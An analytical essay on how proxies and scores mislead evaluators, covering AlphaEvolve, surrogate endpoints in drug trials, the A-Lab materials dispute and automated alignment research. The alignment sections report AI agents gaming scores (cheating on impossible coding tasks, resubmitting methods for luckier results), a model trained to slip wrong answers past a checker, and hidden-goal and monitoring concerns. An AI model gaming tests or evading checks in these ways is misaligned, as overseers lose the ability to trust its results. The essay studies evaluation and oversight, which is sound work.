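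Only a measure of what the first metric omits can expose that kind of failure. Another measure of similarity within clusters would also have given high scores to Amazon's single-book clusters. Evaluators therefore keep a second, different metric out of the search and look at it only at the end, as Xu and colleagues did with the new benchmarks on which ASI-Arch's designs showed smaller gains. The second metric works as a check only while nobody uses it to choose proposals. If an evaluator uses it to pick among ten finalists, it becomes part of the search, and the winner's score on it will be too high as well.

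## Proxies in computing, drug discovery and materials science

An evaluator can trust a good score more when the test measures something closer to the actual goal. In mathematics and computing, a machine can sometimes measure the goal itself. A drug developer usually has to measure a proxy for survival and wait months for the result. A materials laboratory can quickly check whether it has made a compound, but this doesn't show whether the compound is new or useful.

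### Programs that a computer can score

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's search loop for programs, is built for problems that a computer can score (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function called `evaluate` that returns one or more scores. A language model reads some of the earlier programs with their scores and writes an edit. The system applies the edit, runs `evaluate`, and stores the new program with its scores for later rounds. To save computing time, it can test every program on easy cases first and only those that pass on harder ones. An evaluation may take seconds, but the system can use about 100 hours of computing for each one.

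AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) of complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64, and Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods, and `evaluate` ran that program from several random starts. The score combined the lowest number of multiplications reached with the share of starts that reached it, so a more reliable search also counted as progress. The evaluator rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers to ensure that a successful method was exact, not just a close approximation.

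Novikov and colleagues published the method, so anyone can multiply it out to confirm that it works and count its multiplications exactly. The method also applies to larger matrices, which can be split repeatedly into blocks. With five levels of blocks, it multiplies 1,024 × 1,024 matrices using (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, of the multiplications that Strassen's method needs. This count doesn't measure speed, and a program based on the method might run no faster, because additions and moving data also take time. For matrices of real numbers the saving disappears, since each complex multiplication takes at least three real ones.

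Google's engineering results rely on measured speed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the system, reports that a better way of dividing up a large matrix multiplication made one kernel used in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If the kernel took up a share $f$ of the training time, the saving is

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01,$$

which gives an $f$ of about 5%. A large gain on the proxy, the kernel's speed, therefore became a small gain on the target. Even a kernel that took no time at all would have saved only about 5%.

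AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. If the figure comes from live operation, as the wording suggests, it measures the target almost directly.

Only Google has checked the figures for the kernel, the training time and the data centres. An outsider would need Google's code and machines to repeat the measurements, and the announcement doesn't show how much the measurements varied. Google has kept using the scheduling rule, which is some evidence that it works, but not of the exact size of the gain.

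### What has followed since 2025

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures as well as the successes. The system matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Later work has improved some of the records from the original paper. In one case, two other AI systems turned a construction into a proof that a computer could check completely.

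Even in mathematics, the system sometimes scored well without solving the problem. For example, a condition may have to hold at every point on a line, while the checker tests only finitely many points. A candidate can then get a high score despite violating the condition between the tested points. Georgiev and colleagues found several kinds of these loopholes and concluded that the checker's design strongly affects the quality of the results.

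They also found that human knowledge made a large difference. On one problem, the system found only weak constructions until the researchers told it what size was possible, then immediately found much better ones. The researchers usually needed a few hours at most to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, instead describes many months of work on the goals and scoring before the system produced valid solutions. These accounts are compatible because a problem that already has a precise numerical goal takes much less preparation than one whose hidden requirements emerge only when a bad solution scores well.

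Other developers have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. This is evidence that the approach works without Google's internal tools, although the comparison uses AlphaEvolve's published scores rather than new runs.

Google has also turned AlphaEvolve into a product. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers, and general release followed in July 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that the customer's own machines run the evaluator, so the customer doesn't have to share the scoring code or data. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of a large model and that FM Logistic improved its delivery routes by 10.4%. These are claims by the seller and its customers, and the source doesn't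 describe how well tuned Klarna's baseline was.

A score that is good for searching can be bad for accepting results. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, part of the product's documentation, recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests, because it helps the search find failed programs that are close to working. It also recommends large penalties to discourage metric gaming. But a program that fails one correctness test is still wrong, even if it may be a useful starting point for the next attempt, so an evaluator needs a stricter rule for deciding which program to use.

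### Surrogate endpoints and the arrhythmia trial

Novikov and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that require manual experiments, which rules out most of drug discovery. Clinical trials are slow because the outcomes that matter, such as death or disability, may take years to appear. Researchers therefore often measure a surrogate endpoint in place of the outcome itself, such as blood pressure instead of the number of strokes.

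The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogate endpoints in 1989. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must help to predict the outcome, and

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

The equation means that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, also knowing the patient's treatment does not improve the prediction of the outcome. All of the treatment's effect on the outcome must therefore pass through the surrogate. A drug that lowers blood pressure but also damages the heart fails this criterion, because two patients with the same blood pressure face different risks depending on whether they took it.

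The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors had been prescribing drugs that suppress these beats. The trial first gave the drugs to heart-attack survivors and kept only those whose irregular beats were suppressed. It then randomly assigned 755 of these patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo.

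After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 (3.5%) on the placebo. Yet the drugs had succeeded on the surrogate measure, irregular beats, in every patient who entered the comparison. The usual explanation for the deaths is that the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged tissue. A larger trial that measured only irregular beats would have estimated the drugs' effect on them more precisely, but it would not have detected the increase in deaths.

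The reasoning behind the prescriptions confused a correlation across patients with one across drugs. Patients with fewer irregular beats did live longer, but predictive validity depends on whether the drugs that suppress more of these beats also save more lives. People could make the same mistake with architectures, because a new kind of layer can lower the loss without improving performance on useful tasks.

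### More compounds or a better test

Before a trial in patients, drug developers screen large numbers of compounds on cells, proteins and animals. Scannell and Bosley modelled this process in 2016, using the assumptions about test scores and true values that underlie the selection formula. In their model, the developer keeps compounds that score above a threshold, and the key result is the share of these that would succeed.

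Take the version of the model in which one compound in a hundred would succeed. Working out the share for three cases gives:

| Predictive validity | Compounds screened for each one kept | Kept compounds that would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 23% |

Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped slightly more than screening ten times as many compounds. In some conditions, it could offset even a hundredfold difference in throughput. The selection formula is consistent with this finding, but the advantage does not always hold, because screening more compounds becomes more valuable when the test is already good and successes are very rare.

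Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good test. Scannell and Bosley compared one, two and three tests in sequence, where the top tenth of compounds passed each test and the top tenth by true outcome counted as successes. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the true outcome required 14 compounds for each success. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 required 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 required 70. A second test can even make the selection worse if it correlates closely with the first but hardly at all with the true outcome, so agreement between two laboratory tests is not enough to validate either of them.

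Scannell and Bosley also use the model to offer a hypothesis about why good tests might become scarce. Once a test with high predictive validity has led to effective treatments for a disease, there is less reason to look for more treatments, so research moves to diseases with worse tests. This hypothesis is hard to check because the predictive validity of most laboratory tests is unknown, and compounds that fail a test are rarely tried in patients, which would show their true value.

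The software company Schrödinger told Google DeepMind that AlphaEvolve made its molecular simulations roughly four times as fast, which lets companies screen candidates in days instead of months. Developers can therefore test more compounds, but the simulation's results don't correlate any better with the effect in patients, and in this model of drug discovery that correlation often matters more.

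### Rentosertib, from protein to patients

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes an AI-generated drug for the disease. One AI system predicted that blocking a protein called TNIK would reduce scarring, and another then generated molecules to block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that these molecules had to bond with one part of the protein and fill a deep pocket in it.

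Getting from the choice of protein to a candidate for formal preclinical testing took roughly 18 months. The drug, now called rentosertib, reduced scarring in animals and was safe enough in a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy participants for testing to continue. The 18 months cover only the work before human trials, so they are weak evidence of how much AI shortens the whole process.

The phase 2a trial, published in 2025, included 71 patients in China. The researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, in addition to their usual treatment. The main purpose was to measure safety and tolerability. Patients generally tolerated the drug, though some had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

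The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The difference of 119 millilitres is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients. Suppose that the changes vary between patients with a standard deviation of 200 millilitres. The difference between two groups then has a standard error of

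$$200\sqrt{\frac{1}{18}+\frac{1}{18}} \approx 67 \text{ millilitres},$$

and the observed difference is less than two standard errors.

Selection could also account for part of it, because the review quotes one of three dosing schedules. If all three were equally effective and the 60-milligram group had the best result by chance, its average would be about 40 millilitres too high under the same assumption. A higher dose may also really work better, and a larger trial could distinguish between these possibilities.

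Lung capacity is itself a surrogate endpoint. A 12-week trial of this size can't show whether patients live longer, or whether the benefit lasts in a disease that progresses over years. It also can't show that AI chooses better drugs than people do, because it tested one drug against a placebo. Showing that would require comparing the success rates of many AI-designed drugs with those of comparable conventional ones.

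No trial has yet settled whether rentosertib works. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists a second phase 2a trial, which has 60 patients in the United States and, like the first, is designed to test safety and tolerability. *Cardiovascular complications in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* describes the drug as still investigational. *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* names three approved drugs for the disease, and rentosertib is not among them.

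### How the A-Lab chose and tested compounds

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose its target compounds from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. They kept compounds that were computed to be stable or very nearly stable and had no entry in the main database of measured structures. A compound counts as stable here if no mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms has lower computed energy.

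They then removed compounds with rare, toxic or radioactive elements and any that appeared in two collections of published work, which left 432. Of these, 146 would survive in air, and 57 of those had readily available ingredients. For each compound, models trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make it. If these failed, another algorithm used the results to suggest new ones. In 17 days, the robots tried 353 recipes.

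Software analyzed X-ray patterns to determine whether a recipe had worked. X-rays passing through a powder produce a series of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. A neural network compared the measured peaks with simulated patterns and estimated how much of each compound the powder contained. A second program then adjusted a model of the mixture until its calculated pattern matched the measurement, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. A recipe counted as a success if the intended compound made up more than half of the product.

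This test had a weakness that more recipes couldn't fix. The system had no measured patterns of the intended compounds, so it used patterns calculated from their predicted structures. In those structures, every element has its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real materials, two similar elements often share positions at random, and the resulting pattern can look much like the predicted one. A match may therefore mean that the robots have made a disordered material that chemists already know.

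### The dispute over the A-Lab's count

The paper first appeared as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a review, still gives the original result of 41 novel compounds from 58 attempts, or 71%. In 2024, a group of chemists including Leeman, Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the data. They argued that the automated Rietveld analysis was unreliable and that many products were probably known disordered materials, and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

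Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, accepted part of this criticism. They wrote that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and they removed the word from the title. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes out of 57. They then re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 and classed the other four as inconclusive. The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%.

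The correction largely settles the dispute over novelty in the critics' favour, because the revised paper acknowledges that other researchers had previously reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the 57 compounds. It is less clear whether the products were the intended compounds. In each of the 36 confirmed cases, Szymanski and colleagues could explain the X-ray pattern only by including the intended compound, and independent reviewers checked this re-analysis. But the team also counted partially disordered versions as successes and relied on the same X-ray data. Electron microscopy or chemical analysis would provide a different kind of evidence.

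The experiments also provide a rare test of computed stability, the proxy used to select the compounds. Among the 57 compounds, it showed no clear relation to whether the A-Lab could make them. The researchers had already excluded nearly everything unstable, so computed stability may still be useful as a filter. As with the transformers that survived a first round of training, a proxy can remove clear failures and still be unable to rank what remains. Of the 17 compounds that the A-Lab failed to make, 11 failed because of slow reactions, and stability calculations don't cover reaction speed.

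Even a perfect reading of the X-rays would show only what the powder contains. If the goal is a better battery or a cheaper solar cell, someone still has to measure how the material conducts, ages and performs in a device.

### Cost, delay and the harm from a wrong acceptance

| Proposal and test | Cost of a test | Delay | Predictive validity | Harm from a wrong acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
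| Program or mathematical construction, scored by code | Seconds to about 100 hours of computing | Seconds to days | Nearly perfect for an exact mathematical check, lower for a kernel's speed | Usually small, because engineers can restore the old program |
| Architecture, small training run | Hours to days of computing | Hours to days | High for clear failures, low among good candidates | A wasted full-size training run |
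| Drug, surrogate endpoint in a small trial | Dozens of patients and their care | Months, after years of preparation | Often unknown | Injury or death |
| Inorganic compound, automated X-ray reading | One robotic synthesis | Hours to days | Fairly good for what the powder contains, unknown for usefulness | Wasted follow-up work and false entries in databases |

The last column determines how certain an evaluator should be before accepting a proposal. Let $p$ be the probability that the proposal is good, given its test result, $G$ the benefit of accepting a good one and $H$ the harm of accepting a bad one. Accepting is worthwhile if $pG$ exceeds $(1-p)H$, which means

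$$p > \frac{H}{G+H}.$$

If a bad kernel does a tenth as much harm as a good one does good, engineers should try a kernel whenever the probability $p$ that it is good is above 9%. If a bad drug does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, $p$ has to be above 90%. A surrogate that predicts the clinical outcome poorly can't provide that much certainty, however many patients take part, so regulators may have to require trials that measure the outcome itself.

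Short delays also make it easier to discover that a proxy is bad. An engineer who selects kernels by their speed in isolation can soon measure their effect on training, and can collect enough pairs of results to estimate predictive validity. Drug developers get far fewer pairs, because most compounds never reach a large trial. Doctors were already prescribing the arrhythmia drugs when the trial compared the number of deaths.

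## Suggestions for which no good test exists

Researchers could count deaths in the arrhythmia trial once somebody decided to run it, but some proposals cannot be tested this way. Many of these come from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A researcher may argue that a training method would keep a far more capable future system honest, but nobody can safely give such a system real power to see whether it lies. AI companies hope to automate much of this research, so it matters whether success with testable proposals helps with untestable ones.

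### Scores, experiments and arguments

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* divides research by how people can evaluate it. In number-go-up tasks, people can judge a result mostly by a score, as when a new layer lowers validation loss. Other empirical research, which Carlsmith compares to normal science, has experiments but no single score, so readers have to judge what the results mean. For conceptual research, such as an argument about how a superintelligent system would behave, people can do little more than think about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak form of evaluation.

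He is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He also expects success there to help with conceptual research. Automated researchers could run a huge number of experiments on evaluation, for example on ways for one AI system to help people check another's work. These experiments could make people and models better at judging conceptual arguments, though they wouldn't settle the arguments themselves.

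Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't check a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and how. This works less well for AI, because people often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do honest research and much less evidence that a model is. Empirical work also depends to some extent on conceptual work, which is needed to notice when an experiment measures something other than what its designers intended.

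### Ten studies with one shared assumption

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is less hopeful. It argues that AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if they aren't sabotaging anything. The assessment would estimate how likely the next AI system is to pursue a hidden goal. Nobody can measure this directly, so the research has to use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much these results reveal about the new system.

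The paper's central claim is that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. Averaging more opinions reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. In alignment, developers might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

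Combining several studies creates a further problem. Suppose ten studies look for a hidden goal. A safe system passes every study, and an unsafe one passes each with probability 1/3. If the studies are independent, an unsafe system passes all ten with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work. The assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and if it is false, an unsafe system passes every time. The probability of passing all ten is then

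$$0.95 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{10} + 0.05 \approx 0.05.$$

If the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the studies, the chance that it is unsafe after passing all ten is about 1 in 21. Treating the studies as independent would give a chance of about 1 in 59,000. An eleventh study that relied on the same assumption would barely change the 1 in 21 figure.

The paper gives several reasons why errors may be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model share blind spots and can produce more work than anyone can review carefully. Models also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. Eventually, their arguments may become too difficult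 for people to follow. These reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how many undetected errors either kind of research contains. People did detect the errors it cites from current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks.

### Judges trained on known outcomes

The method could be extended by training a judge on proposals with known results and then applying it to proposals without any. Wen, Si and colleagues showed that models can learn to predict which of two testable ideas performed better when tested. Such a judge would be useful for untestable ideas only if the features it learned to recognise in successful testable ideas also separate good untestable ideas from bad ones.

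*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes how developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design an experiment that reveals whether a system is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, even a model that predicts their results perfectly has learned to predict the wrong thing. The developers couldn't discover this by checking the model's predictions about untestable proposals, because there are no results to check them against. Even when two fields can both be tested, a model that predicts well in one may not predict well in the other. Mule and colleagues' small model did much worse on ideas from other fields, and they knew this only because those ideas had results.

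Researchers at OpenAI studied a related problem in 2023, called weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on half of a set of correctly labelled examples. The supervisor then labelled the other half, with some mistakes, and a larger model, the student, learned from those labels. A usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

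where the ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap.

Leike reported that students clearly outperformed their supervisors on a range of language tasks, even when their pre-training compute differed by four orders of magnitude. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which answer people prefer, students did only slightly better than their supervisors. This result is more worrying for research evaluation, which also requires judging quality. Leike took it as some evidence that training on human feedback will stop working well once models know more than the people giving the feedback, though he noted that people differ from small models in many ways.

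In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents searched for better ways to train a strong model under weak supervision. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days, compared with 23% for human researchers in seven days. If those figures are right, weak supervision can work much better than early attempts suggested. However, the gap can be calculated only when correct labels exist. The agents had a score to improve, so the result doesn't establish that their method would work on questions that can't be scored.

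Researchers can at least simulate the transfer to untestable questions by using questions with known answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests using completed research projects that a model can't have read about. The evaluators hide the results, treat the projects as untestable, and check the judge's answers afterwards. They could also use questions that experts can answer and ordinary judges can't, as in a sandwiching evaluation. A judge that fails is clearly not ready, but passing shows only that it can transfer between questions with known answers.

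### Expert preferences in place of outcomes

If no outcomes exist, expert opinions can serve as the labels. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

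Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Afterwards, their judgements matched those of researchers from outside the discussion 68% of the time when made with strong confidence, but only 49% of the time overall. The benchmark therefore uses only the 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals, that one researcher scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate expert accuracy at 77%, which is how often other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal. These pairs were chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better, so experts would agree less often on typical proposals.

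The models scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 did best, but its lead over chance is weak evidence of skill. If the 92 pairs were independent, a guessing model's score would have a standard error of about 5.2 percentage points, and the best of 19 such models would be expected to score about 59.6%. The pairs share proposals, which makes the scores noisier still. Fable 5's improvement from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately, is better evidence.

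Some of the models' errors came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

A model that scored 100% would match the experts' preferences, but the experts could still be wrong. Nobody ran the proposed experiments to produce the labels, and specialists in Wen, Si and colleagues' study did no better than chance at predicting which published method had performed better. But preferences also reflect whether a question is worth answering, which an experimental result does not measure. In the recorded discussions, about 21% of disagreements were over how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility, and 23% were over empirical expectations, such as how widely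 a technique would work. Experiments could settle some of the second group.

### Planting flaws to test the judges

Evaluators can also create known outcomes by inserting a flaw into an answer of unknown quality, so that the new version is very probably worse than the original. A judge who can't tell the two apart has failed, and evaluators can see this without knowing how good the original was. Leike calls the damaged versions tampers. He cautions that the results depend heavily on which flaws people insert, and that it is difficult to make the flaws natural.

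At OpenAI, his team had people insert bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding tasks and trained a critic model to point them out. The critic missed far fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, but the test bugs were produced the same way as the training bugs. The critic gave people no clear benefit when they judged solutions with bugs that a model had made itself.

Ho and colleagues' experiments on research proposals show the same problem. GPT-5.4 rejected nearly all the proposals with planted mismatches, but the models in the study approved most of the proposals that human researchers considered weak as written. Anyone who ran only the planted-flaw test would have greatly overestimated how well such models screen real proposals.

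The estimate of how many flaws remain depends heavily on whether natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Suppose reviewers of a safety assessment find 16 of 20 planted flaws and 8 natural ones. If they find natural flaws at the same 80% rate, the assessment had about 8/0.8 = 10 of them, and about 2 remain. If they find natural flaws at only half that rate, 40%, it had about 8/0.4 = 20, and about 12 remain. The reviewers would see the same results in both cases.

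Developers can make the flaws harder to find by training a model to hide them. In one OpenAI experiment that Leike described, researchers trained an "honest" model to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems and a "sneaky" model to write wrong ones, and trained both to convince a small checking model. As training continued, people with 45 seconds per problem became faster and more accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When the researchers trained only the honest model, and only for correctness, people became less accurate. This suggests that developers can train a model to write work that people can check. But the training relied on known answers, and a model trained to fool a small checker may produce different flaws from those of a sincerely mistaken researcher.

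### Anthropic's ten measurable failures

A third approach is to replace an untestable goal with something measurable. There is no score for "make the model aligned", but many specific alignment failures can be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) covers ten such failures, including stating known falsehoods under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick.

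Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

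$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80% of the distance on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't score well while neglecting one benchmark. The program also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

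According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always reduced the failure in Petri, a tool that uses one AI system to provoke misconduct in another over several turns. In another experiment, agents that optimised a single benchmark didn't find a method that worked more generally. Using several proxies and hiding one therefore seems to have prevented much of the overfitting that would have come from optimising a single score.

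For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans submitted each idea once and never saw a score, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. For deception, Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the distance and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over all their ideas. In the same summary, the agents' lead over the best human idea is only 20%.

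Chen and colleagues also gave 30 runs a human idea as a starting point, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. All the agents had already read the published literature, so this doesn't show that they could manage without human research.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the 39 became a reported method. The monitor may have missed some cases, though it could read the agents' reasoning, and the agents weren't trying hard to hide what they did.

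In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. This test is less convincing than the main study because Petri was used both to guide the search and to measure the final result.

The benchmarks can't detect a failure that nobody has thought of, or one too rare to appear in a short test. Some failures may emerge only when an agent works for days, which would make each trial slow. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and a method could have damaged abilities they didn't measure. The blog version of the study is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title describes the evidence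 more accurately because it adds "well-characterized" and drops "reliably".

### Good engineering, rejected research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions without a score. These were the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions by human researchers. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agents' papers.

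The agents completed all the engineering, including literature searches, repairs to broken software and hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, yet the agents had abandoned these hypotheses after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then concluded that no detector of the intended kind could work.

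Repeated feedback didn't fix the projects. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human authors later raised, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The AI reviews may be less useful than they look, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

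Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The human authors also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same problems, so the problems don't seem specific to one model. These agents were skilled at running experiments but lacked the judgement to decide which experiments would answer the question.

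### Is checking easier than doing?

Leike argues that evaluating research is easier than producing it, particularly in alignment. If so, people can supervise a system that does better research than they do, and AI assistants can help them go further. The AI reviewers found faults that the agents couldn't fix, which gives Leike's argument some support.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023), alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that people who can't do a piece of work can't reliably choose who should do it. If they choose badly, they may not notice, and then they have no reason to try again. Jonathan Paulson replied in the comments that this argument would also rule out delegation that works, since no single person could design an iPhone, yet Apple's chief executive successfully relies on the work of others.

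Wentworth answered that delegation usually succeeds because the buyer could have done the work, or because the product is standardised and experts can recognise each other's mistakes. His uncle, who runs a septic business, paid for a custom app to track customers and got a slow, buggy one. The uncle could see that the app was bad, but he hadn't been able to judge in advance which developer was competent.

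Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, concluded that the deciding factor is whether a non-expert can verify success. President Kennedy would not have needed to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the moon. By this reasoning, where nobody can verify success, relying on human researchers is no safer than relying on AI. Wentworth largely agreed, but added that people can verify more as they learn more about alignment.

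Ideas seem easier to judge once there are results to read, since reviewers agreed with each other more about conference papers than about the proposals in the Stanford study. But the work they reviewed hadn't been selected for its ability to convince them. If approval predicts merit only weakly, the most convincing of 1,000 arguments will stand out far less in merit than in persuasiveness, and without outcomes nobody can measure how weak the link is.
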